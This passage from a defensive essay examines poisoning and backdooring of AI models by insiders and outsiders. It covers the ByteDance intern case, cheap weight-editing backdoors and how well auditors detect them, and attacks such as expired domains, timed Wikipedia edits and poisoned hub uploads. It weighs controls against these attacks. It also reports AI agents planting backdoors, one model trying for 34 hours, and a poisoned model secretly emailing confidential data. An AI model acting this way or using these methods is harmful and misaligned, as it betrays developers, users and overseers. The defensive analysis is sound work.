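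Executives are a particular risk because they can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence any internal review. Junior engineers lack that authority, but they handle the data and weights directly and attract less notice. Controls that stop an engineer may therefore fail to stop an executive.

An outsider who takes over an employee's account gains most of the same technical access. In a scenario that Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, Chinese intelligence officers steal engineers' credentials and use them to study the company's data filters. They then use public code repositories to publish poison that will pass those filters. The intruders never have to alter the company's dataset, so a record of changes to it would show nothing unusual. But they lack an employee's sense of what looks normal, and logins from unfamiliar places or at odd hours may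 expose them. If investigators trace the activity, it will lead them first to an innocent employee whose credentials were stolen.

Contractors who write or label examples can poison the data they supply, even if they have no access to code or weights. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to examine purchased data more strictly than their own, but say that suppliers still lack good ways to prove that data hasn't been tampered with. A company's ordinary controls can also miss contractors. Anthropic's biological weapons filters, for example, failed to cover contractors' conversations for eleven months.

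An AI agent that writes training code has an insider's access but isn't deterred by the threat of prison. Banerjee and Aarne worry that a misaligned agent could tamper with the training of its successor, although they thought models at the time probably lacked the ability. That judgement already looks dated, given that Claude Mythos 5 spent 34 hours in a test trying to plant a backdoor in an open-source project. An attacker could also deliberately poison a coding agent and, once a developer uses it, gain access to that developer's training code without recruiting anyone.

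### The ByteDance case

The best-known accusation against an insider is that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, interfered with training. The accusation did not involve a backdoor.

ByteDance said in October 2024 that the intern had maliciously interfered with model training. According to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024), the company denied any effect on its online operations or other commercial projects. It also said rumours of millions of dollars in losses involving more than 8,000 processors were exaggerated. ByteDance then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company sought 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, its expenses and a public apology. It alleged that Tian had tampered with code in June and July 2024 because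 he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources.

In an interview in October 2026, Tian admitted only to stopping or freezing a colleague's jobs about five times over some ten days, according to ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). He said that the colleague had been shutting down other people's work and that managers had done nothing. Former colleagues responded that the interference began in March 2024, affected two projects and lasted until the end of July.

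#### How colleagues say they found it

Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) gives the colleagues' timeline and warns that it is one side's version and that Tian had not responded to it. The colleagues say that the failures looked like faulty hardware and that the monitoring figures stayed normal. Engineers in two time zones worked in shifts to find the cause. Tian attended the daily meetings, so he could have learned what the engineers planned to check next.

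On 30 July, an engineer examining a machine that kept failing found altered code in a standard software library. Login records showed that only Tian and the people responsible for the machine had logged in. The next day, the team found programs in his personal directory that matched the faults. ByteDance ended his internship in August.

If this timeline is right, tracing the interference took more than four months, even though it was repeatedly crashing or spoiling large training runs. A backdoor would not have disrupted the runs, so nobody would have had a reason to open that machine.

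#### What the court established

ifeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report based on the ruling itself. The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan, about $70,000, for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages. ifeng adds that it rejected the 8-million-yuan claim and the demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still pending in mid-October 2026. The ruling and Tian's own admission therefore establish misconduct, but they don't settle whether it lasted ten days or nearly five months.

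Whether this was model poisoning depends on whose account is right. Stopping a job wastes time and computing power but doesn't corrupt a model. *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, an unsigned report against Tian, alleges that he also altered colleagues' trained weights, which would count as poisoning. It also mentions "login backdoors", meaning ways into the computers rather than behaviours hidden in a model.

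Banerjee and Aarne leave attacks on training infrastructure out of their analysis, though they consider them quite plausible. The ByteDance case suggests that a grudge may be enough to motivate such an attack. In a separate case, a court sentenced an algorithm engineer to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer system. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes it as Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model.

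### Small edits to the weights

An insider can now plant a backdoor without the computing power or time needed to train a model. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results behind Microsoft's warning that editing a few neurons could turn an agent into a sleeper agent. The technique, called Lazarus, worked on three open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters.

The researchers edited seven neurons in the 8-billion-parameter model. When they used 23 recorded agent sessions to prepare the edit, the model produced the payload in 98.8% of triggered test sessions. With about 2,400 recorded sessions, that rose to 99.7%. A 27-billion-parameter model was harder to control, at 51.0% and 83.7%. The payload never appeared in the ordinary sessions they tested. These figures measure how often the model predicted the attacker's command when given a recorded session, so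 they may not match the success rate of an agent acting freely.

The edits were hard to detect from benchmark scores. The unedited 27-billion-parameter model completed 41 of 88 computer tasks, and two edited versions completed 37 each, a difference that chance could easily produce. Scores on mathematics problems fell by zero to about seven percentage points, and the largest drop was two problems out of 30.

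In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) used AI agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, to plant backdoors in five small models that process both images and text. Three of these models screen images for unsafe content. The trigger, a change too faint for people to see, made them pass 93% to 100% of the images they would otherwise have blocked. The other two models answer questions about text in pictures, and the trigger made them give a fixed false answer in 78% to 100% of cases. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by at most two percentage points.

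Each successful attempt cost less than $30 in fees for the agent, and those on the image-screening models took one to two and a half hours. Anthropic's safety filters blocked one attempt and let the others finish. In the Lazarus study, too, an AI agent had found the central idea by itself. Write access to the weights may therefore matter more than expertise, which would enlarge the group of employees who could plant a backdoor. But the largest model in either study had 31 billion parameters, so neither shows how well such edits would work on a leading commercial model.

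#### Whether an auditor would notice

Banerjee and Aarne gave low priority to direct changes to the weights because crude damage shows up in a developer's loss records. Lazarus weakens that argument because its edits barely affect ordinary predictions, though they do leave marks in the weights. To test detection, Zeng and colleagues gave two AI models a mixture of 114 edited and 103 unedited checkpoints, one at a time and without the originals for comparison. They also built a statistical detector and tested it on 66 of the checkpoints.

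| Auditor | Edited checkpoints flagged | Edited checkpoints called clean | Clean checkpoints wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 41.2% | 1.9% |
| Statistical detector | 91.4% | 8.6% | 9.7% |

In the remaining cases, the AI models reached no verdict. GPT-6 Astra reached none for 99% of the clean checkpoints, so a developer could almost never use it to confirm that a checkpoint was clean. Its alarms were still worth investigating, because it was 75 times as likely to flag an edited checkpoint as a clean one, while the statistical detector was only about nine times as likely. All the edited checkpoints came from three base models and one family of edits, and detection could be worse for other models or edits.

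The auditing agent that Dabholkar and colleagues used did better, flagging all seven edited models and no clean ones. But with so few edited models, the true detection rate could be as low as 65%, at 95% confidence.

A developer investigating an insider has an advantage over these auditors because it should have the original weights. Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base before deployment and after each update (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, whereas these backdoor edits make large changes in a few places. The comparison is only as trustworthy as the stored original, so people who can edit a model shouldn't also be able to replace that original.

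### What controls would catch, and what they cost

Microsoft's recommendations are advice to others, so they don't show how it restricts its own staff. The measures in Anthropic's Risk Report, such as sandboxes and transcript review, limit what a model can do more than they limit who can alter it. Huxiu reports that ByteDance dismissed the intern, informed an industry compliance alliance and went to court. Banerjee and Aarne propose stronger controls over data and weights, but concede that many of them slow work enough to deter companies from adopting them.

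#### Two-person approval

If a second person must approve every change to a dataset, a filter or a released model, a lone insider or an intruder with one stolen account can't change anything unnoticed. Two people working together still can, as can an executive with the power to waive the rule.

The approver also has to recognise the problem. An engineer can read a changed line of code, but nobody can spot a backdoor by reading through eight billion weights, and Draganov and colleagues' poisoned examples looked harmless. For weights, the approver would do better to confirm which training run produced the file and whether testers examined that same file.

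The main drawback of requiring approval is the time reviews take. If 200 changes a day each took ten minutes to review, the work would take about 33 hours and require about four full-time reviewers. Coding agents could multiply the number of changes. A developer could have an AI model review them, provided it is not a copy of the one that wrote the code.

Banerjee and Aarne also suggest dividing the data filters among separate teams, so that no ordinary employee knows the whole system. They acknowledge that this could make the filters worse and would concentrate knowledge in the few people who oversee all the teams.

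#### Signed records of data and checkpoints

A signed checksum would expose a model swap or any edit made after signing, however small. A finished model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a computer reading 2 gigabytes a second could check in about 17 minutes. Developers can repeat the check while the model is in use to confirm that customers are getting the version that passed its tests.

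But Zeng and colleagues stress that the protection from signing depends on trusting the signer, so an insider who controls the signing key could approve a poisoned file. Signed data records have the same limitation. They would show an investigator who added a set of examples and whether anyone changed it later, but they wouldn't make the examples safe.

Training is harder to protect because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed version to compare them with. Saving that trillion-parameter model after each of 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes, not counting the gradients and other data that Banerjee and Aarne would ideally keep. Saving it every thousand steps would take an affordable 200 terabytes, but investigators could then date a change only to within a thousand steps.

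#### Tamper-proof logs

Write-once storage prevents an insider from erasing the record of who logged in, what they changed and who approved it. Such logs make an attack riskier and narrow the list of suspects, but they don't stop it. In the colleagues' account of the ByteDance case, login records linked Tian to the altered machine within a day. Apparently nobody had checked the records for this purpose before, so they may have been available for months without being used.

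Logs also miss whatever the developer doesn't record. According to *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, the changes at ByteDance were in software environments that the team's version control system did not track. Recording more takes storage and, above all, staff to read the logs. Write-once storage also makes it hard to delete personal information from the logs if the company later has to.

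#### Repeatable training

A developer can check part of a training run by rerunning the recorded code on the recorded data from one saved checkpoint and comparing the result with the next. A mismatch would reveal that someone had edited the weights in between or run different code. The check would miss poison in the recorded data or code, because the rerun would reproduce it.

Large training runs aren't normally repeatable, because small differences in the order of calculations add up. Banerjee and Aarne say that auditors who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play, and they call for more research on the problem. Making a run exactly repeatable usually slows it down, but it would have helped at ByteDance, where colleagues say that altered code put the data in a different order each time, so they couldn't replay the faults. If a normally repeatable run stops being repeatable,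 that is a reason to investigate.

Repeating a whole training run would double the computing bill, but a developer can repeat a sample of it. If the developer divides the run into 100 segments and repeats five at random, it pays about 5% more. If only one segment was tampered with, the sample has a 5% chance of including it. If 20 were, the chance of catching at least one rises to 68%. For a one-time edit, the developer would do better to rerun the segments during which the access logs show that someone logged in without a clear reason.

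## What outsiders can reach, and the documented cases

Controls on staff and internal systems do little to stop outsiders, who don't need access to those systems. An outsider can publish poisoned text or images that developers collect for training, or offer a poisoned model or dataset for download. Researchers have shown that both attacks can be cheap, but there is no publicly confirmed case of an outsider maliciously poisoning a widely used language model.

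### Poisoning the data that developers collect

Early researchers of data poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could change the training data, and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested whether an outsider could change that data.

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. If a domain on the list has expired, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the old addresses. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a popular dataset, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. Carlini and colleagues bought a few such domains, served no images from them and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

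The researchers also trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%). The model gave a chosen image the wrong label they wanted in 60% of cases, though this figure is rough because they tried only ten labels. $60 would have bought far more than 1,000 images.

Wikipedia was vulnerable in a different way, because developers train on snapshots that it publishes twice a month. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot preserves whatever each page contained when it was copied. Pages were copied on a predictable schedule, so an attacker could time an edit to be copied before editors removed it. From records of past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that a well-timed malicious edit to the English Wikipedia had at least a 6.5% chance of ending up in the snapshot. At that rate, poisoning 250 articles would take about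 3,800 edits, which editors would probably notice. The chance could be higher on pages that few people watch, or in some smaller languages, where the estimate was as high as 25.3%.

#### What the maintainers changed

After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the maintainers of six image datasets published a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file does. The researchers also gave the most popular download program an option to discard any image whose hash no longer matches.

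Checking image hashes stops the expired-domain attack, but it also discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so checking would have discarded more than 60% of the images still available. Website owners had resized or re-encoded many of the images that didn't match. Three datasets released after the researchers first published their findings did not include hashes.

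For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying pages in random order, or delaying each snapshot so trusted editors could remove vandalism. They estimated that a one-day delay would let editors undo 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% after five minutes. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the vulnerability.

The $60 price applies to image datasets as they stood in 2023. Developers train language models largely on stored crawls of the web, so an attacker has to change a page before the crawler visits it. Hashes can't detect that change, because they only reveal changes made after the crawl, and nobody has a trusted earlier version of the whole web to compare it with.

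### What model hubs check

An outsider can avoid a developer's data filters by publishing a model, but then has to persuade someone to use it. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, the largest hub, which hosts more than a million.

Hubs can scan uploads for malicious programs. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the security company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, notes that in July 2025 Hugging Face's library for loading datasets also dropped a risky option to run code supplied with a dataset. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a year later, they used a malicious dataset to run code on one of its machines, then collected credentials. An intruder who gained write access to a hub's stored models could replace them for every later customer.

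Malware scans don't examine what a model has learned. A hub could run a backdoor detector on every upload, but if poisoned models are rare, most of the detector's alarms would be false. The hub also doesn't know what each customer will use a model for, so it can't test the situations that matter most to that customer.

Popularity is not a safeguard either. The infected package that topped Hugging Face's trending list in May 2026 copied its description from a genuine OpenAI release. According to Hive Security, it recorded more than 244,000 downloads within 18 hours. Automated requests can inflate such counts, so the number of victims may be much smaller.

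#### Whether provenance would be enough

Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that open weights offer little reassurance because nobody can work out a model's full behaviour by inspecting them. Semgrep, a security company, wants independent auditors and standards for recording where models come from. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that the problem is integrity, so customers need a verified history of the model, repeatable training and a way to detect tampering more than the ability to read the weights.

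The two largely agree on the remedy, a signed history of the model. It would expose an impostor who copied OpenAI's description, but it would not reveal poison already in the genuine model.

Checksums are also less useful for modified models, which are supposed to differ from the original. Schneier (2026), in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*, quotes the security company ProjectDiscovery on "abliterated" models, which are altered to remove their tendency to refuse requests. Hugging Face hosts abliterated versions of most popular open models. A customer who wants a modified model is safer modifying the developer's original weights in-house.

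### Demonstrations by researchers

The strongest evidence that poisoned models are feasible comes from people who have built them. In 2023, the French company Mithril Security edited an open model called GPT-J-6B so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon, while its other answers stayed much the same. Mithril then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a name that differed by one letter from that of the real developer, EleutherAI. This demonstration, called PoisonGPT, showed that a public hub would host a poisoned model under a misleading name, but Mithril announced what it had done and did not show that anyone was harmed. AISLE overstates this when it cites PoisonGPT as proof that such attacks have "already happened in the wild".

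Later demonstrations planted more dangerous behaviour. In 2025, *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* introduced BadSeek, a backdoored model that its creator trained in about half an hour on fewer than 100 examples. BadSeek was meant to challenge the belief that an open model is safe if it runs on the customer's own computer. Running a model locally keeps prompts away from the developer's servers, but a poisoned agent can still send them elsewhere.

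Kaplan (2026) demonstrated this in *The Mole in the Model* with a model small enough to train on a desktop computer. When a user mentioned confidential drug research, the model tried to send the details to an outside address using a dummy email tool, then gave a helpful answer that didn't mention the email.

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep (TechNews, *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*, 2026), made a model write code with a flaw that could let an intruder run commands. SecurityLab's *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (2026) reports that the work took about an hour and ten training examples. ProjectDiscovery's poisoned model, run through OpenAI's Codex, stole a project's credentials when the trigger appeared. slabb's *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU* puts the cost below $50.

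| Demonstration | Parameters | Training examples | Reported cost | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 0.5 billion | About 200, half poisoned | Minutes on a desktop | Tried to email confidential data; no success rate |
| Paxton-Fear | – | 10 | Under $100 | Regularly wrote insecure code; no success rate |
| AISLE | 8–117 billion | Usually 2,500, about a third poisoned | About $30 | Payload in 100% of 613 triggered tests and none of 328 others |
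| ProjectDiscovery | 7 billion | – | Under $50 | Stole credentials when triggered; no success rate |

AISLE's results are the most informative, because it tested five models from developers in China, the United States and Canada and counted how often the backdoor fired by mistake. The perfect scores are less conclusive than they look, because the tests included only four source files that the models had not seen in training, and those four were used in 463 of the 613 triggered tests.

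Paxton-Fear used ten examples, far fewer than the 750 that the poisoned agents in *SilentCall* needed, possibly because the task was easier. According to SecurityLab, the insecure code appeared in response to new requests and in unfamiliar subject areas, which suggests a general tendency more than a backdoor with a narrow trigger. If so, a customer could find it by checking ordinary answers for security flaws.

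Most of these demonstrations come from companies that sell security products, which gives them a reason to stress the danger, but academic studies have produced similar backdoors. The low prices cover only the training, not the harder job of getting a valuable target to install the model and give it access to something worth stealing.

### The DeepSeek claim

The best-known claim that an outsider poisoned a commercial language model concerns DeepSeek-R1. In the post *Poison in the Pipeline* (2025), Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, who publishes jailbreaks for new models under that pseudonym, presented the case as an example of data poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne repeat the claim as fact, citing only that post. In their account, Pliny put malicious text in public code repositories, DeepSeek trained on it, and users could then get past the model's safeguards.

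People could observe the model's answers and the text in the repositories. DeepSeek hasn't published its training data, so they can only infer that it trained the model on that text and that this caused the answers.

Live search could produce the same result. DeepSeek's chat service could search the web while using R1, so the model might have read the repository when a user asked the question. That would be prompt injection, and the weights would not be poisoned. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* describes a similar case in which Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen chatbot to produce obscene lyrics. Some observers called it poisoned training data, though Pliny did not. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at Cato Networks, concluded that a key phrase had led the chatbot's search tool to Pliny's repository, and classed the attack as indirect prompt injection. The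 wording of the request alone might also have bypassed R1's safeguards, as ordinary jailbreaks often do.

The training explanation is conceivable, since a few hundred documents can be enough for a simple backdoor and people copy popular repositories. But a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers is harder to achieve. Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pretraining data, and later safety training apparently overwrote only this kind.

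R1's weights are public, so a tester could settle much of the question by running the model offline. The tester would compare the planted phrase with similar unpublished phrases, then repeat the comparison on a model trained before the text appeared. If only the planted phrase worked, and only on R1, training would be the likely cause. Without such a test, the claim is unproven, and live search explains the reported behaviour at least as well. The claim is therefore weak support for Banerjee and Aarne's statement that attacks on AI integrity are already happening.

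### What the incident record contains

Other people have tampered with real systems without permission, or tried to. The Pravda network and Poison Fountain both published material that may have reached training data, but neither is confirmed to have changed a model's weights.

An anonymous post, *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset and it stayed up*, describes a poisoned dataset that stayed available for six months and had 2,400 downloads. The author says Hugging Face removed it within 48 hours of learning about it but had no way to warn people who had downloaded it. The dataset's page is gone, so outsiders can't easily check the story. The post also says loading a dataset often runs its code by default, although Hugging Face had removed that option from its library in 2025. The post is a reason to ask what hubs do after an incident, but it is not reliable evidence that this one happened.

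Malicious poisoning has been confirmed outside language models. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, reported in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to mislead Gmail's spam filter by reporting spam as legitimate. The filter learned from users' reports, so the attackers could submit poisoned data directly and soon see whether their messages got through.

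Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open language model. Kaplan looked for evidence that any government supplies its country's developers with ready-made backdoors and found none.

Carlini and colleagues searched more systematically for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images. In one dataset they found a single such domain, which its new owner was using to show advertisements. In LAION-400M they examined a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious. The search covered only one attack method on two image datasets, and it ended years before the current generation of AI agents appeared.

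### Why the record is thin

Successful attacks may simply have gone unnoticed. Suppose that n attacks have taken place and that each had an independent chance d of becoming public. The chance that none of them did is

(1 − d)^n.

If d is 50%, the probability that five attacks would leave an empty record is only about 3%. If d is 10%, an empty record is compatible with up to 28 attacks at the usual 5% threshold, and if d is 1%, with nearly 300. Nobody knows d, but it could well be low for a backdoor with a rare trigger, because its victims would have little reason to suspect the model.

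Kaplan offers a precedent from cryptography. In 2006, NIST approved a random number generator designed by the US National Security Agency. Researchers showed in 2007 that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the agency had done so, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. The suspected backdoor had stayed in widely used products for about seven years, even though experts found the weakness early. Nobody has publicly found an equivalent in a major AI model.

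The other explanation is that attackers have easier options. Someone who poisons web pages may wait months for a developer to train and release a model, and the poison may not work. Prompt injection can work the same day on an unpoisoned model, and stolen credentials give an intruder direct access. The people behind the fake OpenAI package could reach users of AI models, but they chose ordinary data-stealing malware. Criminals also routinely buy expired domains to spread malware or take over email accounts. They could have poisoned image datasets the same way, but Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone was doing so.

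This evidence is biased, because security companies can detect malware much more easily than poisoned weights. Even if the two were equally common, the public record would contain far more cases of malware.

Which explanation is more plausible depends on the attacker. Ordinary criminals want quick returns, so they probably prefer malware and stolen passwords. An intelligence service can wait years for access to one target and has good reason to keep its success secret, so the absence of known attacks is much weaker evidence that it hasn't poisoned a model. Criminals' preferences could change as more companies give AI agents access to money and credentials.

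Hubs could reduce the uncertainty by searching for backdoors. Suppose a hub scanned 10,000 randomly chosen modified models with a detector that catches 88% of a certain kind of backdoor, investigated every alarm and found no real case. It could conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one in 2,900 of its modified models contained a backdoor of that kind. The result would not apply to kinds that the detector can't recognise.
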